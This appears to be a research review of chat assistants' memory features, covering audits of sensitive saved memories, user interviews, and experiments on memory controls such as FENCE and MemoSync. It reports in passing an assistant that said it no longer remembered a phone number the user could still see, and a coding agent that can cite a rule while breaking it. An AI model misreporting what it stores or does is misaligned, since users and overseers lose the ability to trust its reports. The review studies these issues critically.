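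OpenAI had promised training and steering rather than a guarantee, and the counts from Zaman and Hoque give a hint of whether the training had any effect. Overall, the number of memory updates was about 4% of the number of conversations. For symptoms, the rate was 2% (125 updates and about 6,100 conversations mainly about them), and for stigmatized conditions it was just over 4% (135 updates and about 3,100 conversations). ChatGPT may therefore have been somewhat less likely to save symptoms, but the counts show no sign that this was true of stigmatized conditions, where saving something could do the most harm. The comparison is crude because Llama labeled conversations and memories separately, so a memory about depression could come from a conversation that Llama had put in another category.

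Garimella used a much narrower definition of "highly sensitive" and found only 84 such memories, or 0.7%, from 46 users. They included mental health crises, addiction and immigration status. Garimella classed 23 of the 84 as medical records, one of which named six drugs, most with doses. A user who found that list in her settings would have little reason to care that it was one memory in several hundred.

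### Rewording a question before sending it

Dash and colleagues also built Attribution Shield, a tool meant to keep ChatGPT from saving sensitive memories. Before the user sends a message, a language model predicts what ChatGPT would save from it and suggests a less personal wording. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" Unlike a notice or a settings page, the rewording also keeps the personal detail from reaching OpenAI.

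The researchers tried three open models, either training them on about 87 examples from five users or showing them ten examples in the prompt. They judged 78% to 84% of a model's predicted memories to be very similar to ChatGPT's real ones. They then tested the rewording on 36 messages. GPT-4o rated the new version less revealing in at least 94% of cases, and the researchers thought about nine in ten of the reworded messages still got a useful answer.

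This test compares the two wordings but omits the most important step, which is comparing the memories ChatGPT would write after reading them. ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana" from a request in which the user stated nothing about themselves. It could just as easily save "User is looking for ways to quit cannabis" from the reworded question.

Removing personal details from a question can also make the answer less useful. In one message in the paper, a woman gave her age, weight, symptoms and blood sugar result and asked whether she might have diabetes. If the tool removes her test result, the assistant loses the information it most needs to give a good answer. She might do better to keep the details and use a temporary chat.

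### Who donated their data, and what the archives leave out

The volunteers in both audits were unusual. Karnam and colleagues accepted only regular users, who have had more time to accumulate memories than most people. They found that 54% of participants had a special-category entry. That percentage would probably be lower among occasional users, though the share of entries in special categories might not change much. Of Dash and colleagues' 80 participants, 58 were men. Zaman and Hoque used a collection that *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, describes in more detail. About two-thirds of the people in it were men, and only 10.7% paid for ChatGPT Plus.

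All the participants agreed to give researchers their chat history for a small payment. People who worry most about privacy probably declined, and they may also tell ChatGPT less, delete more or switch memory off. Some participants may have removed embarrassing conversations before donating. These effects would bias the results in different directions, so it is hard to say whether the audits overstate or understate how much sensitive information ChatGPT saves for a typical user.

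The biggest limitation is that the archives record only memories saved as separate entries. From April 2025, ChatGPT could also draw on a user's whole chat history without adding entries. Some participants probably had both kinds of memory by the time they exported their data, but the audits covered only the saved entries. In a test in the summer of 2026, Jarin and colleagues deleted the chat history and then asked ChatGPT about personal details one at a time. The share of personal attributes they found this way was 31.3 percentage points higher than the share in the memory that users could see, which suggests that a visible list can miss many details.

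Neither audit covers the profile that ChatGPT now revises in the background, and repeating the audits for that profile would be difficult. Zaman and Hoque write that, as far as they know, ChatGPT's current export no longer contains memory entries. They also found no memory field in their Gemini export, and nothing comparable for Claude. Researchers could instead ask volunteers to copy out ChatGPT's memory summary, but it is incomplete and wouldn't show which message led to each line.

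## What users say in interviews and surveys

ChatGPT archives can show that the assistant saved "User takes sertraline", but researchers have to ask users whether they knew about the entry or would have objected to it. Most studies that ask such questions are interviews with a dozen or two users, so they show how people reason about memory but not how common each line of reasoning is. The two studies that focus on ChatGPT's memory also appeared before its memory summary became the main view.

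### What people think memory is

*Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, by Zhang, Ma and colleagues, reports interviews with 18 people in China, most of them students in their twenties. The researchers asked participants how they thought an assistant's memory worked, what they were willing to share with it, what worried them, and how they wanted to control memories from creation to updating. ChatGPT was the main example.

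Participants' answers fell into four groups. Some believed that memory lasted only for a single chat. Others thought that the company trained the model further on their conversations, so that what they said became part of its general knowledge. A third group thought the assistant processed what users told it and kept the important parts. One of them described it extracting points and putting them in a separate "memory", which is close to how ChatGPT's saved memories work. Many participants said they didn't know. One was unsure whether ChatGPT had a memory at all, and another, an AI researcher, had never used the feature.

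These beliefs affect which controls people would think of using. Someone who believes that a new chat starts from nothing has no reason to look for a review panel, and may mention a diagnosis assuming it will disappear. Someone who thinks memory is a kind of training may fear that strangers could get the diagnosis out of the model, and may see no point in deleting an entry. Zhang and colleagues argue that the first belief encourages people to reveal too much. That seems likely, but they didn't compare what people with different beliefs had told ChatGPT.

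For *AI Never Forgets* (2026), Chen, Molina and colleagues interviewed 20 ChatGPT users from varied backgrounds. Most were unpleasantly surprised to learn what ChatGPT remembered about them. ChatGPT already had a settings page for memories and showed a notice when it wrote a saved entry, so neither feature had kept these users well informed.

Participants also said that ChatGPT's memory was more detailed and accurate than a person's and that it never forgot. Users who believe this have little reason to check their entries. Yet in their audit, Dash and colleagues found entries with little or no visible support in what the user had said. Some of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees had noticed errors themselves. One, who studied combustion, found that old questions on the subject kept coming up in answers about unrelated coursework.

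Xu and colleagues cite two 2025 papers led by Brennan Jones, *From Storage to Interpretation* and *Users' Expectations and Practices with Agent Memory*, for the finding that users often have an incomplete idea of what an assistant remembers, how it recalls those memories and how they change its answers.

Some people don't know that chat assistants have memory. In *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States about what they tell assistants about their disabilities. One, a ChatGPT user, learned during the interview that assistants keep memories. The sample is too small to estimate how common this is. Even if it had been random, one in 12 would be compatible with anything from under 1% to about 38% of users. It wasn't random, and most participants had used assistants for more than a year and several worked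 in software or assistive technology, so unawareness may well be more common among ordinary users.

### Consent before, correction after

The people Zhang and colleagues interviewed about ChatGPT wanted control over its memory at nearly every stage. One wanted to "manually control what is added and what is not", and another wanted to decide whether to keep each memory after ChatGPT had drafted it. A third suggested that ChatGPT show a warning icon and ask for approval before replacing old information with new. Others wanted to edit and delete entries afterwards, sort them under headings, or have them expire.

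Participants were especially uneasy about the assistant inferring things they had never told it. One compared this to "running naked". Participants wanted the assistant to tell them what it had inferred and let them delete it, and one also wanted to know how confident it was in its inferences.

Some of these wishes were for features ChatGPT already had. One participant imagined a window like a browser's incognito mode that would switch memory off for a while, which is roughly what temporary chat does. Another complained that users couldn't modify memories, although they could delete them individually. A wish for a control can therefore mean that the control is missing or that the user hasn't found it. If the user hasn't found it, adding a second one would not help much.

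Zhang and colleagues recommend holding each new memory as "pending" until the user approves, edits or rejects it. They acknowledge that this could overload users and make them tired of privacy decisions. Their participants described what they would like but did not try using such a feature.

Users of AI companions, which people talk to for company or role-play, want similar controls but differ on where they should apply. For *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan interviewed 14 users of companions and virtual characters in two rounds. The eight people in the second round talked about times when a companion had remembered something, forgotten it or raised it unprompted. One said it would be more acceptable if the companion "asked me before using" what it remembered. Another wanted an editable store where they could mark entries as wrong or outdated, and two more talked about inspecting,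 changing or deleting memories.

The participant who wanted to be asked before the companion used a memory had deliberately started a new conversation, and the companion brought an old personal issue into it. Zhang and colleagues recommend asking for confirmation earlier, before the system stores a memory, but approving the memory then would not have prevented this. A user might gladly let a companion store the story of a breakup and still not want it mentioned during an unrelated task.

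Nobody in the second round argued against being asked for permission, but Guo, He and Quan warn that this doesn't show a shared preference. Another story from the same interviews suggests why. One participant was happily singing karaoke, two days after a low mood, when a companion asked "are you okay?" Asking permission to mention the low mood could have been just as unwelcome, because the request itself would have brought it up. The paper recommends that such requests not reveal their subject, which seems hard to do while still giving the user enough information to answer.

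Edits also have to last. A participant in *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), a long-running study of a companion, reported that the companion understood a correction immediately but "later it would forget again." An edit box can give users a false sense of control if it accepts their correction but the old interpretation comes back.

### What people wished an assistant would forget

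Xu and colleagues surveyed people about something they had told an AI assistant and later wished it would forget. Participants described the situation, the kind of information, when they began to want it forgotten, what worried them, and what they had done about it. They did not have to repeat the information itself. The final data covered 179 incidents from 146 people in the United States.

Three researchers independently coded the same 30 incidents and agreed on 14 categories. Two of them then coded the rest and added a fifteenth, for stigmatized or taboo activities. After 143 incidents they had stopped finding new categories, so they recruited another 50 people as a check, and the 15 categories did not change.

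| Category | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Personal identifying information | Names, addresses, phone numbers |
| Health | Symptoms, diagnoses, treatment |
| Finances | Income, debt, banking |
| Legal and administrative proceedings | Lawsuits, custody, immigration |
| Professional identity and career | Job hunting while still employed |
| Intimate body and sexual information | Sexual and reproductive experiences |
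| Romantic and intimate relationships | Problems with a partner |
| Family and close relations | Private facts about relatives |
| Risky interpersonal relationships | Tensions outside family and romance |
| Emotionally vulnerable disclosure | Shame, loneliness, fear |
| Negative self-image | Feelings of inadequacy |
| Adverse life events and trauma | Victimization, a death |
| Stigmatized or taboo activities | Behavior that others may condemn |
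| Cultural and ethnic background | Ancestry, heritage |
| Ideological beliefs | Religion, politics |

Only about four of these match the GDPR's special-category data: health, sexual information, ethnic background and ideological beliefs. A legal definition of sensitive data would probably miss much of the rest. For example, "I feel like a failure next to my sister" contains no diagnosis, but many people would hate to see it again on a settings page or in an answer.

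This is a problem for systems that treat sensitive topics separately. Xu and colleagues point out that Claude's published list doesn't name emotional vulnerability, negative self-image, interpersonal conflict, adverse life events or career-sensitive circumstances. Claude may recognize some of these in practice, but a user going by the list can't count on it to leave the remark about her sister out of memory or to tell her when the remark is saved.

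People may want an assistant to remember one fact about a topic but forget another. Xu and colleagues give the example of someone who is happy for an assistant to remember that they work in tech, but not that they are looking for another job while still employed. The second fact could get the user into trouble with their employer.

### Why the incidents are not a measure of demand

The survey can't show how common these wishes are. Before the main questions, the researchers screened out anyone who had never wanted an assistant to forget something, so all 146 participants had wanted this.

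The survey shows that each kind of wish exists, but the category counts aren't much help in judging how common each one is. Participants had to report one incident and could add up to two more, so some contributed more than others. They also chose which incidents to report, and may have picked the most memorable ones or avoided the most embarrassing. For these reasons, Xu and colleagues don't present the frequencies as estimates of prevalence.

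It also misses an important group, people who don't realize that an assistant might have remembered something they would want it to forget. A user whose chats have led an assistant to conclude that she is anxious, and who has never opened the settings, has no incident to report. A reported incident also doesn't prove that a memory write took place. Some participants worried that the model had "ingested" what they said, which sounds more like training than memory.

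Participants' accounts help explain why existing controls come too late or seem too difficult. Some participants hadn't thought about storage when they typed their messages. Some had shared more than they intended while distressed, short of sleep or drunk. Others had needed to include sensitive details to get useful advice about a relationship, a legal problem or their health. Afterwards, some couldn't find the right conversation, some searched through a long list of memories, and some did nothing because they didn't know what would work.

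A write notice would have helped people who didn't realize the assistant was storing anything. It would have helped someone who was drunk less, and it would not have helped someone who had already deleted the information but still doubted it was gone.

### Four refusals of a control on each message

Taheri and colleagues asked participants about specific designs, including a control on each message that sets whether the assistant remembers it. Eight of the 12 discussed this idea, and four turned it down.

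They gave different reasons for refusing the control. One was content with memory as it was. Another didn't want the assistant to remember them at all. A third said they didn't notice when ChatGPT saved something, so they wouldn't notice when it didn't, and would never use the control.

The fourth person gave the most interesting reason, that nobody can say in advance when a fact will be relevant. This participant, who uses a power wheelchair, had told an assistant that caregivers prepared things for them in the morning. Afterward, whenever the assistant suggested a glass of water before bed, it added a reminder to have the caregivers loosen the bottle cap, even when no caregiver was there. A control on the original message would only have let the participant choose whether the assistant remembered the caregivers, but the participant wanted it to remember them and bring them up only when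 relevant.

That is a good objection to asking for consent only when the assistant saves a memory, but it applies to some entries more than others. Someone who never wants an assistant to store a pregnancy test result can say so without predicting every future conversation.

The other four gave mixed answers. The participant who had just learned about memory found such options "helpful". One wanted a single button for managing memory in each chat, one preferred memories that expired when a project ended, and one thought the model probably just needed better training.

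Five participants discussed having a visible record of what the assistant stores and where the information in an answer came from, and all five liked the idea. One said they might share more if they could see what the assistant would save. Another wanted the assistant to explain why it was bringing up an earlier remark, much as a source label does.

The interviewer introduced these designs herself, and she had told participants that she was also disabled and used assistants every day. Taheri and colleagues think this made the conversations more candid, but it may also have made her ideas harder to reject. I would therefore give the four refusals somewhat more weight than the five approvals.

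### When remembering is the useful part

Seven of the 12 participants welcomed an assistant that remembered their disability or other facts about their bodies. One had told ChatGPT about using a wheelchair and was pleased when it later suggested accessible outings without a reminder. Another was tired of repeatedly telling a smart speaker that they were blind.

For some of these users, memory is close to an accessibility feature. Repeating information takes more effort for people who type slowly, so a design that remembers less by default, or asks them to approve each fact, burdens them more than other users. Taheri and colleagues make this point about designers who respond to privacy problems by weakening memory. It is also a reason to avoid frequent confirmations, unless the user can answer them with very little effort.

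Companion users instead valued memory for making a character seem human. One of the people Guo, He and Quan interviewed said that a character who remembered without prompting felt "like a real person". Another praised a companion for asking whether the jasmine they had picked earlier was dry yet. A "Used 1 memory" banner under that question might weaken the effect, though the interviews didn't test this.

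Other people want no memory at all. A participant in the study by Zhang and colleagues hoped that an assistant would treat each task independently. One of the disabled participants used ChatGPT without an account because they didn't want it to build up a picture of who they were, and accepted having to explain their needs every time. Another wanted it to remember everything as long as nobody else could get into the account, so securing the account matters more to that person than being able to review what it remembers.

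More control can also lead people to reveal more. *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026) reports interviews with users of AI companions. Some felt more in control of how the companion saw them because certain apps let users remove things. One found it "a lot easier to feel comfortable and share, or even overshare". This is a benefit if the control works as users think it does, but if deletion leaves copies behind, they may end up worse off than someone who had no delete button and didn't share.

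### Wanting control and using it

One of the people Zhang and colleagues interviewed had turned on ChatGPT's memory but "never opened the management interface". The same participant complained that ChatGPT "will only tell you what the updated memory is" and not which memory it had used. This suggests that the participant had seen write notices despite never opening the interface, though it is only one person's account.

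The participant who never noticed ChatGPT saving anything shows that notices don't reach everyone. Among the 12 people in the study by Taheri and colleagues, another had memory on and had never checked it. Two unusually committed users did inspect what their assistants remembered, but even they didn't rely on the standard settings page. One used developer tools and called the ordinary settings "quite buried". The other regularly asked each assistant what it knew, found the answers "90% right" and corrected the rest.

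Other evidence suggests that few people use memory controls. When Xu and colleagues asked 15 people to deal with an unwanted memory in a test app, only three found the memory page unaided. In the chat archives, users also rarely asked ChatGPT to save anything, but they might still want to reject some of what it saves by itself.

The interviews suggest that users can care about controlling memory even if they rarely use the controls. Some don't know about the controls, some can't find them, and some have tried correcting the assistant and decided it wasn't worth the effort. Others value a control that they expect to use rarely. The participant who had just learned about memory called the ability to see and delete it "a safety net".

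When an assistant updates its memory silently, users have no cue to check the memory controls. If few users open these controls, the company shouldn't rely on users to catch its mistakes or assume that they agreed to them.

A survey could separate these explanations by asking a representative sample of an assistant's users whether they thought memory was on, whether they remembered seeing a notice, and when they last opened the panel. Participants would then check the setting and read what the assistant had stored. Researchers would learn little from asking only "Do you want more control over your data?", since hardly anyone has a reason to say no.

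### The assistant and the company behind it

Some people distrust memory controls because they doubt that deleting a memory also deletes the company's copy. One participant in the study by Zhang and colleagues could delete a memory on the screen but remained "skeptical whether it will be deleted from their database." A companion chatbot user in *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* was sure that the provider kept a copy. Several people in the survey by Xu and colleagues had deleted something, or asked the assistant to forget it, but still didn't know whether it was gone.

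Taheri and colleagues found that whether people thought mainly about the assistant or the company behind it helped explain how much they disclosed. Six participants focused on the assistant, which they saw as nonjudgmental and needing the facts in order to help, and found it easier to talk to than people. Three focused on the company and told the assistant less than they would tell a person they trusted. Two of those three were among the lightest users, so unfamiliarity may explain part of the pattern.

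A larger survey suggests that people's willingness to use an AI tool depends a good deal on whether a technology company receives their data. Taheri and colleagues cite 2026 research by the American Foundation for the Blind in which 60% of respondents said they would prefer an AI reader to a human for sensitive documents if the tool neither saved nor shared the images. Only 17% of disabled respondents would prefer the AI reader if a technology company received the images. Although the questions were about images of documents rather than chat memory, the gap is large enough to be relevant here.

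A review panel mainly addresses what the assistant will bring up later. It can reassure someone who doesn't want a diagnosis mentioned while they're planning dinner, but it does less for someone worried about their data on the company's servers. One of the cautious participants, who works in assistive technology, said more control might persuade them to share more. The strongest control they could think of was running the assistant entirely on their own device.

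## Experiments that compare memory controls

Interviews can show that people want control over an assistant's memory, but not whether a particular interface gives it to them. To test that, researchers have to vary the interface and measure whether users notice memory writes, understand what the assistant has stored, correct its mistakes, and trust it. An interface can improve one of these outcomes without improving the others.

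### A filter in front of memory

With FENCE, the gate that Xu and colleagues based on their survey of unwanted memories, users make their main decision when they first open the app. They see the survey's 15 categories, all selected for protection, and deselect any they are happy for the assistant to remember. A second screen explains how protected and normal conversations differ.

From then on, a small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, checks her messages for the 15 categories. If she writes about a recent breakup and asks whether she should see a doctor, it should detect health, romantic relationships and emotional vulnerability. If her settings protect none of these, the conversation stays normal and can contribute to memory. If they protect at least one, the app puts the whole conversation into a "Vanishing" state, which keeps it out of memory and deletes it after 24 hours unless she extends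 this to three days or a week. A banner above the message box names the categories and lets her switch the conversation to "Protected", which keeps it in her history but out of memory, or to "Normal".

The filter runs locally, but Google's Gemini writes the replies, so Google still receives what she typed. FENCE limits what the assistant can bring up later and isn't designed to protect her from the company.

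### Fifteen people, with and without the filter

Xu and colleagues compared FENCE with ordinary memory controls, such as a review panel. All 15 participants had previously wanted an assistant to forget something. Each tried both versions, in varying order, using an account that already contained 12 memories and eight conversations. The researchers wrote each participant a fictional scenario that resembled that participant's own experience. Participants sent the same prepared message in both versions and then did whatever they thought would stop the assistant from remembering it. They filled in a questionnaire after each version.

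| Median rating | Ordinary controls | FENCE | Rated higher / same / lower with FENCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability | 5.75 | 6.25 | 10 / 2 / 3 |
| Understanding of how memory behaves | 3.5 | 4.5 | 12 / 2 / 1 |
| Trust | 3 | 4 | 10 / 3 / 2 |
| Mental effort (lower is better) | 4 | 3 | 2 / 6 / 7 |

The differences in usability, understanding and trust were statistically significant, but the difference in effort was not.

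The study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the filter itself, because FENCE users also saw an explanation of memory during setup and a banner stating what had happened to their conversation. With the ordinary controls, they often had to guess. They improved most in understanding why the app had or hadn't saved something, which the banner explains. Testing a third version with ordinary memory and an equally clear banner would show whether a good notice could have produced most of the gain. The questionnaire also measured only how well participants felt they understood memory and didn't test what they knew.

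With the ordinary controls, three participants found the memory page, seven others asked the assistant to forget the information, and two deleted the conversation. One participant asked the assistant to forget a phone number and, after it confirmed, tested it by asking for the number. The assistant claimed not to remember, but the number was still visible in the chat, and the participant said, "I don't believe it."

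### How often the filter makes mistakes

Xu and colleagues tested the filtering separately on 1,300 messages. They used 50 invented and 20 real messages for each category, plus 250 messages with nothing sensitive in them. Three researchers decided which categories fit each message, and the majority's choice counted as the correct answer for the models.

Qwen found 82% of the labels the researchers had applied, and 68% of its own labels were right. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a commercial model, found 94%, but only 66% of its labels were right.

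The filter can miss a label and still keep a message out of memory. The message about the breakup fits three categories, and detecting any one of them is enough. But one false label is also enough to keep a whole conversation out of memory. Judging by the published scores, Qwen applies a category that doesn't fit about 4.5% of the time. If those errors were independent, Qwen would apply at least one of the 15 categories to about half of all ordinary messages. The real rate is probably much lower, because false labels are likely to cluster on messages that are sensitive in some other way. Even so, the longer a conversation is, the more likely it is to get a false label.

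Xu and colleagues argue that false alarms are the less serious mistake, because users can put back something the filter excluded, while an unwanted memory is harder to undo. But by default, the app also deletes the conversation 24 hours after a false alarm, so their argument holds only if the user notices before then. "Protected" would be a safer default, because it keeps information out of memory without deleting anything.

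The filter can also correctly identify sensitive content and still exclude material the user needs. One participant pointed out that a fictional character's traumatic past is sensitive, but a writer needs the assistant to remember it for the next chapter. The same participant noted that some conversations run for months or years, so excluding an entire conversation because of a single remark is "not ideal".

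### Letting users see the memory

Researchers were building interfaces for viewing a chatbot's memory before ChatGPT had memory that lasted between chats. Memory Sandbox, a 2023 prototype, let users see and change what a chatbot was keeping track of. According to the project's code page, hzhfred's *chatbot-memory-hci*, users otherwise had no way to do this, so they misunderstood what the chatbot remembered and conversations broke down. Memory Sandbox was a precursor to today's review panels, but the project demonstrated a design and did not test whether such panels work.

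Yan, Fischer and Clos's pilot study, *Remembering Things Makes Chatbots Sound Smarter, but Less Trustworthy* (ACM *CUI '25*, 2025), compared a chatbot without memory, one with memory, and one with memory that users could inspect as a visual network of connected facts. Participants rated how likeable, intelligent and safe the chatbot seemed. Memory alone lowered the ratings, and memory with the visualization raised them.

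Xu and colleagues cite this result as evidence that visible memory improves users' assessments. The evidence is weak because the abstract gives no sample size or effect sizes and calls the findings preliminary. The abstract is also hard to reconcile with the title, which suggests that memory made the chatbot seem more intelligent.

*Tailored to you* (2026), an experiment that followed people over several sessions, did not support the finding that memory alone lowers ratings. Participants whose chatbot personalized its answers from memory rated its competence and appropriateness about the same as a control group did, and reported about the same regret over what they had shared. All three differences were smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. The experiment varied whether the chatbot used memory, but not whether users could see the memory.

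Visible memory can also make people more worried about privacy. Cox, Lee and Ooi (2023), in *Comparing How a Chatbot References User Utterances from Previous Chatting Sessions*, ran a three-week study of a chatbot that quoted users' earlier remarks, paraphrased them or didn't mention them. Users thought the chatbot was more intelligent when it referred to earlier remarks, but quoting them raised privacy concerns. An exact quotation makes clear that the chatbot has kept a user's words, so the concern may reflect a better understanding of what it had stored. If so, an interface designed only to reassure people would have removed that useful understanding.

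### Approving each memory first

*MemoSync* reports a much larger experiment, with 132 participants, though it concerns agents that write code. Each participant spent about two hours working with an agent on two rental websites. The researchers assigned 44 participants to each of three versions of the agent's memory.

In the automatic version, the agent saved memories without review. Participants could read a summary and ask for changes in conversation, much as ChatGPT users can. In the second version, participants and the agent could both edit a shared text file. In the third, called MemoSync, participants approved each memory before the agent saved it and chose which memories it would use for each request. The agent also cited memories as it worked, and a separate check afterwards showed whether it had followed them.

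After each session, participants saw a list of everything in the agent's memory. They rated how well each item matched what they wanted stored, how completely they thought the agent remembered it, and how much they thought the agent had applied it.

| Average result | Automatic | Shared file | MemoSync |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match between stored content and participants' wishes | 77.6% | 66.2% | 88.0% |
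| Accuracy about what the agent remembered | 87.1% | 76.2% | 93.6% |
| Error in judging how far a memory was applied (ratings from 1 to 5) | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Score on the coding tasks | 47.7% | 51.1% | 59.8% |
| Times participants checked memory | 7.3 | 8.7 | 70.3 |
| Times they approved or changed something | Under 1 | Under 1 | 25.3 |

Participants with the shared file could read the agent's entire memory, yet they had the least accurate idea of what it contained. The researchers think these participants lost track as the file grew. Participants in the first two versions hardly ever changed anything, which fits the earlier evidence that few people use memory controls unprompted.

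MemoSync's participants did far more checking and approving, but they didn't report a higher workload or take detectably longer. This is the best evidence so far that confirmation can burden users less than its critics expect. But two hours is too short for people to tire of the requests, and some of the nine developers who later used MemoSync for a week wanted fewer of them. Approving a rule for a website is also different from deciding whether an assistant should remember a diagnosis.

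The accuracy score has a serious flaw because it can't distinguish knowledge of the agent's memory from trust in it. Every item on the list was in the agent's memory, so the correct answer was always the highest rating. A participant who assumed that the agent remembered everything perfectly would have scored 100% without reading the items. Adding some plausible memories that the agent had never stored would have fixed this. The first measure has a similar gap because it leaves out anything participants wanted the agent to remember but the agent never saved.

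MemoSync cut participants' average error in judging whether memories were applied roughly in half. This result is more convincing because the researchers compared participants' beliefs with an AI model's assessment of the finished code, so rating everything highly wouldn't guarantee a good score.

The experiment tested several features together, so it can't show how much confirmation contributed. MemoSync's participants already did better on the coding tasks in the first session. The researchers think this was because the system was better at extracting and selecting useful memories. MemoSync's lead over the automatic version was also less clear when the researchers accounted for where each memory should apply, such as in one project or all of them.

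### Source labels and announcements

The citations in MemoSync work like source labels, but they appear while the agent is still working. During the week-long trial, one developer saw the agent cite a wrong memory and stopped it immediately. Another left the agent running while writing a paper, and returned to find that the separate check had flagged a memory the agent hadn't followed, a problem the developer said they would previously have missed. These are only anecdotes, but they suggest that people can catch errors this way without looking for them. The separate check matters because the agent produces the citations itself and can cite a rule while breaking it.

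Evidence about write notices is much more indirect. *Transparent Conversational Agents*, by Reimann, Kunneman and colleagues, appeared in the same ACM proceedings as the visualization pilot. According to its abstract, 56 people each had three spoken conversations with an agent that either told them what it could do or didn't. Those who were told spoke to it at greater length but did not understand its abilities significantly better. Both groups learned what it could do by using it. A memory notice could likewise make users more careful without teaching them what the assistant has stored.

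### Why more trust is not more control

If FENCE's banner had told participants that a conversation was "kept out of the AI's memory" while the software saved everything, they would probably have trusted the app just as much unless they tested it. Trust ratings measure what an interface leads people to believe, so they can't show whether people have control, which depends on the software doing what they chose.

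*Semantic Commit* (2025) tested an interface that helps people resolve conflicts between new information and what an AI already remembers. One of its main questions was whether the interface made people feel more in control. In one task, participants imagined being the system that managed someone else's memories. Because the memories weren't their own, this task can show how people handle conflicting entries, but not whether they would notice a mistake about themselves.

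Trust can reduce control, because people who trust a system check it less. One participant saw FENCE detect sensitive information as expected and decided there was "no point" in following up. That saves effort if the filter is right, but makes the participant less likely to notice when it misses something. In the week-long trial of MemoSync, six of the nine developers let the agent work for longer stretches as the week went on. They may have learned that the agent was reliable or become complacent.

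People may also disclose more when they feel in control, as one companion user noticed. Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein found this in experiments published in 2013, before chat assistants had memory. If a filter like FENCE has the same effect, its users will tell the assistant more. If the filter keeps 82% of sensitive details out of memory, a user would have to share more than five times as many before the assistant remembered more than it would have without the filter. But the company would receive every extra detail the user typed.

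A better test would give some participants a filter that works and others one that often fails, then measure whether the second group trusts it less. If both groups trust it equally, their ratings would be weak evidence about whether users can protect themselves.

### The missing trial

None of these experiments compares write notices with silent updating in a deployed assistant, and no other published experiment seems to. Companies may have run such tests internally.

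A useful trial would randomly assign consenting users of a real assistant to four groups. The first would get silent updates, the second a notice with the full text of every new memory, the third notices only for sensitive memories, and the fourth a request to approve each memory. All groups would have the same model, memory system and review panel. The trial should last about three months, because people's attention to notices is likely to fade.

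To test whether participants notice when the assistant saves a memory, the researchers could occasionally ask them whether it had saved anything in their last conversation, including when it had saved nothing. To test whether participants know what the assistant remembers, the researchers could show each of them ten real memories and ten plausible fakes and ask which ones the assistant held. This would avoid the flaw in the *MemoSync* questionnaire, because someone who said yes to everything would get half the answers wrong.

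Researchers could measure correction without planting errors in anyone's account. At the end, participants would read everything the assistant had stored and mark what was wrong. System logs would show which other errors they had already fixed and how long those had lasted. The researchers could then compare each person's trust with the number of errors in their stored memories. They should also record how much sensitive information participants shared and how many good memories the fourth group lost by dismissing requests.

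The trial would need to be larger than any of the experiments above. Suppose users correct 10% of wrong memories under silent updating and 20% with notices. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 200 wrong memories in each group. If half the participants had one wrong memory each, each group would need 400 people, or 1,600 across the four groups. That is a large sample for a university team, though a company with millions of users would need only a tiny fraction of them.

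For a synthesized profile, the second group's notice would need a different form, such as a weekly list of changed lines. Independent researchers could run a smaller version of the trial with an assistant they built themselves, but participants might not talk to it about their health or relationships, where mistakes in memory can do the most harm.

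## Reported reactions, privacy complaints and the law

Until someone runs such a trial, press articles, forum posts and court filings are the main public record of how people react to memory in real assistants. Journalists have often criticized memory features, but there have been few formal complaints about them, and no regulator seems to have decided a case on them. EU data protection law still applies to almost everything an assistant stores about a user.

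### What people objected to, and what they kept

Willison published his objection to ChatGPT's hidden profile on May 21, 2025, six weeks after ChatGPT began using the whole chat history. He argued that getting good results from a language model depends on controlling its input. With the saved list, he could read ChatGPT's notes and delete the unhelpful ones, but the new feature "removes that control completely". The "Half Moon Bay" sign was a harmless example. More seriously, he had to repeat an experiment on whether ChatGPT could work out where a photo was taken, because he realized it could tell from his old chats which town he was in.

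Willison left the feature on anyway because he wanted to see what ordinary users see. Reading the profile reassured him a little. He had worried that joke requests, such as asking ChatGPT to pretend to be a Russian walrus, would have too much influence, but he thought the summary showed good taste. He wanted memory that stayed within a project, which OpenAI released three months later. He was much happier with an early version of Claude's memory because each search of old chats appeared on the screen, so he could see when Claude was using them.

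Other critics worried more about what the profile contains than about control over it. In *What LLMs Know About Their Users* (June 2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier quoted Willison's findings and predicted "a whole new world of intimate surveillance." Even an accurate memory can hurt, as when Facebook's automatic "Year in Review" video, recalled by Axios, showed a father smiling pictures of his daughter, who had recently died of cancer. A panel for correcting errors wouldn't have helped him, because the pictures were accurate.

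In June 2026, Amanda Caswell of Tom's Guide argued that the gaps in ChatGPT's summary matter most for things the system has inferred. Users can quickly spot and delete a wrong fact they stated themselves, but a wrong assumption can affect every later answer and is the hardest thing to see. Caswell kept the feature on and thought most people should, because it saves them from repeating themselves. She advised checking the summary for accuracy from time to time.

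Android Authority's *I’m not letting Gemini know everything about me*, from early 2026, describes being happy to use Gemini at work, where a business contract limits what Google can do with the data, but not for family life. It asks how anyone could realistically go back and erase something after Gemini had been learning about them for years. The article is only partly a reaction to memory, since much of it concerns Gemini's access to Gmail and Photos.

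In January 2026, Gemini repeatedly prompted Brady Snyder to connect his Google apps, as described in Android Central's *Gemini keeps asking me to turn on Personal Intelligence*. He decided to keep Personal Intelligence off, then discovered that part of it, the memory of past chats, was on by default even for people who pressed "Not now". Snyder writes about phones for a living, yet he had misunderstood which features were on. He chose to keep the memory feature on.

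Some users complained that they couldn't get memory at all. In the OpenAI forum thread *So OpenAI’s solution to the EU’s privacy laws is*, a European user called memory one of ChatGPT's most useful updates and objected to paying full price without it. The user thought OpenAI should have provided meaningful consent and real deletion instead of excluding Europe.

### What these reports can show

A single report can prove that a failure happens. The large sign in Willison's picture proved that memory could change an answer without a label, and Snyder's article shows that someone can decline one feature and unknowingly keep another. Neither shows how often these failures happen. People tend to publish striking cases, which can make failures look more common than they are. But most failures are harder to notice than Willison's sign, so many probably go unreported.

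Willison, Caswell and Snyder all had reservations about memory but kept at least some of it, so a company shouldn't treat leaving memory on as approval.

Press coverage of research doesn't add independent evidence. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026) covers the audit by Dash and colleagues, who couldn't determine how many of the memory writes happened "behind the scenes" and how many came with a notice.

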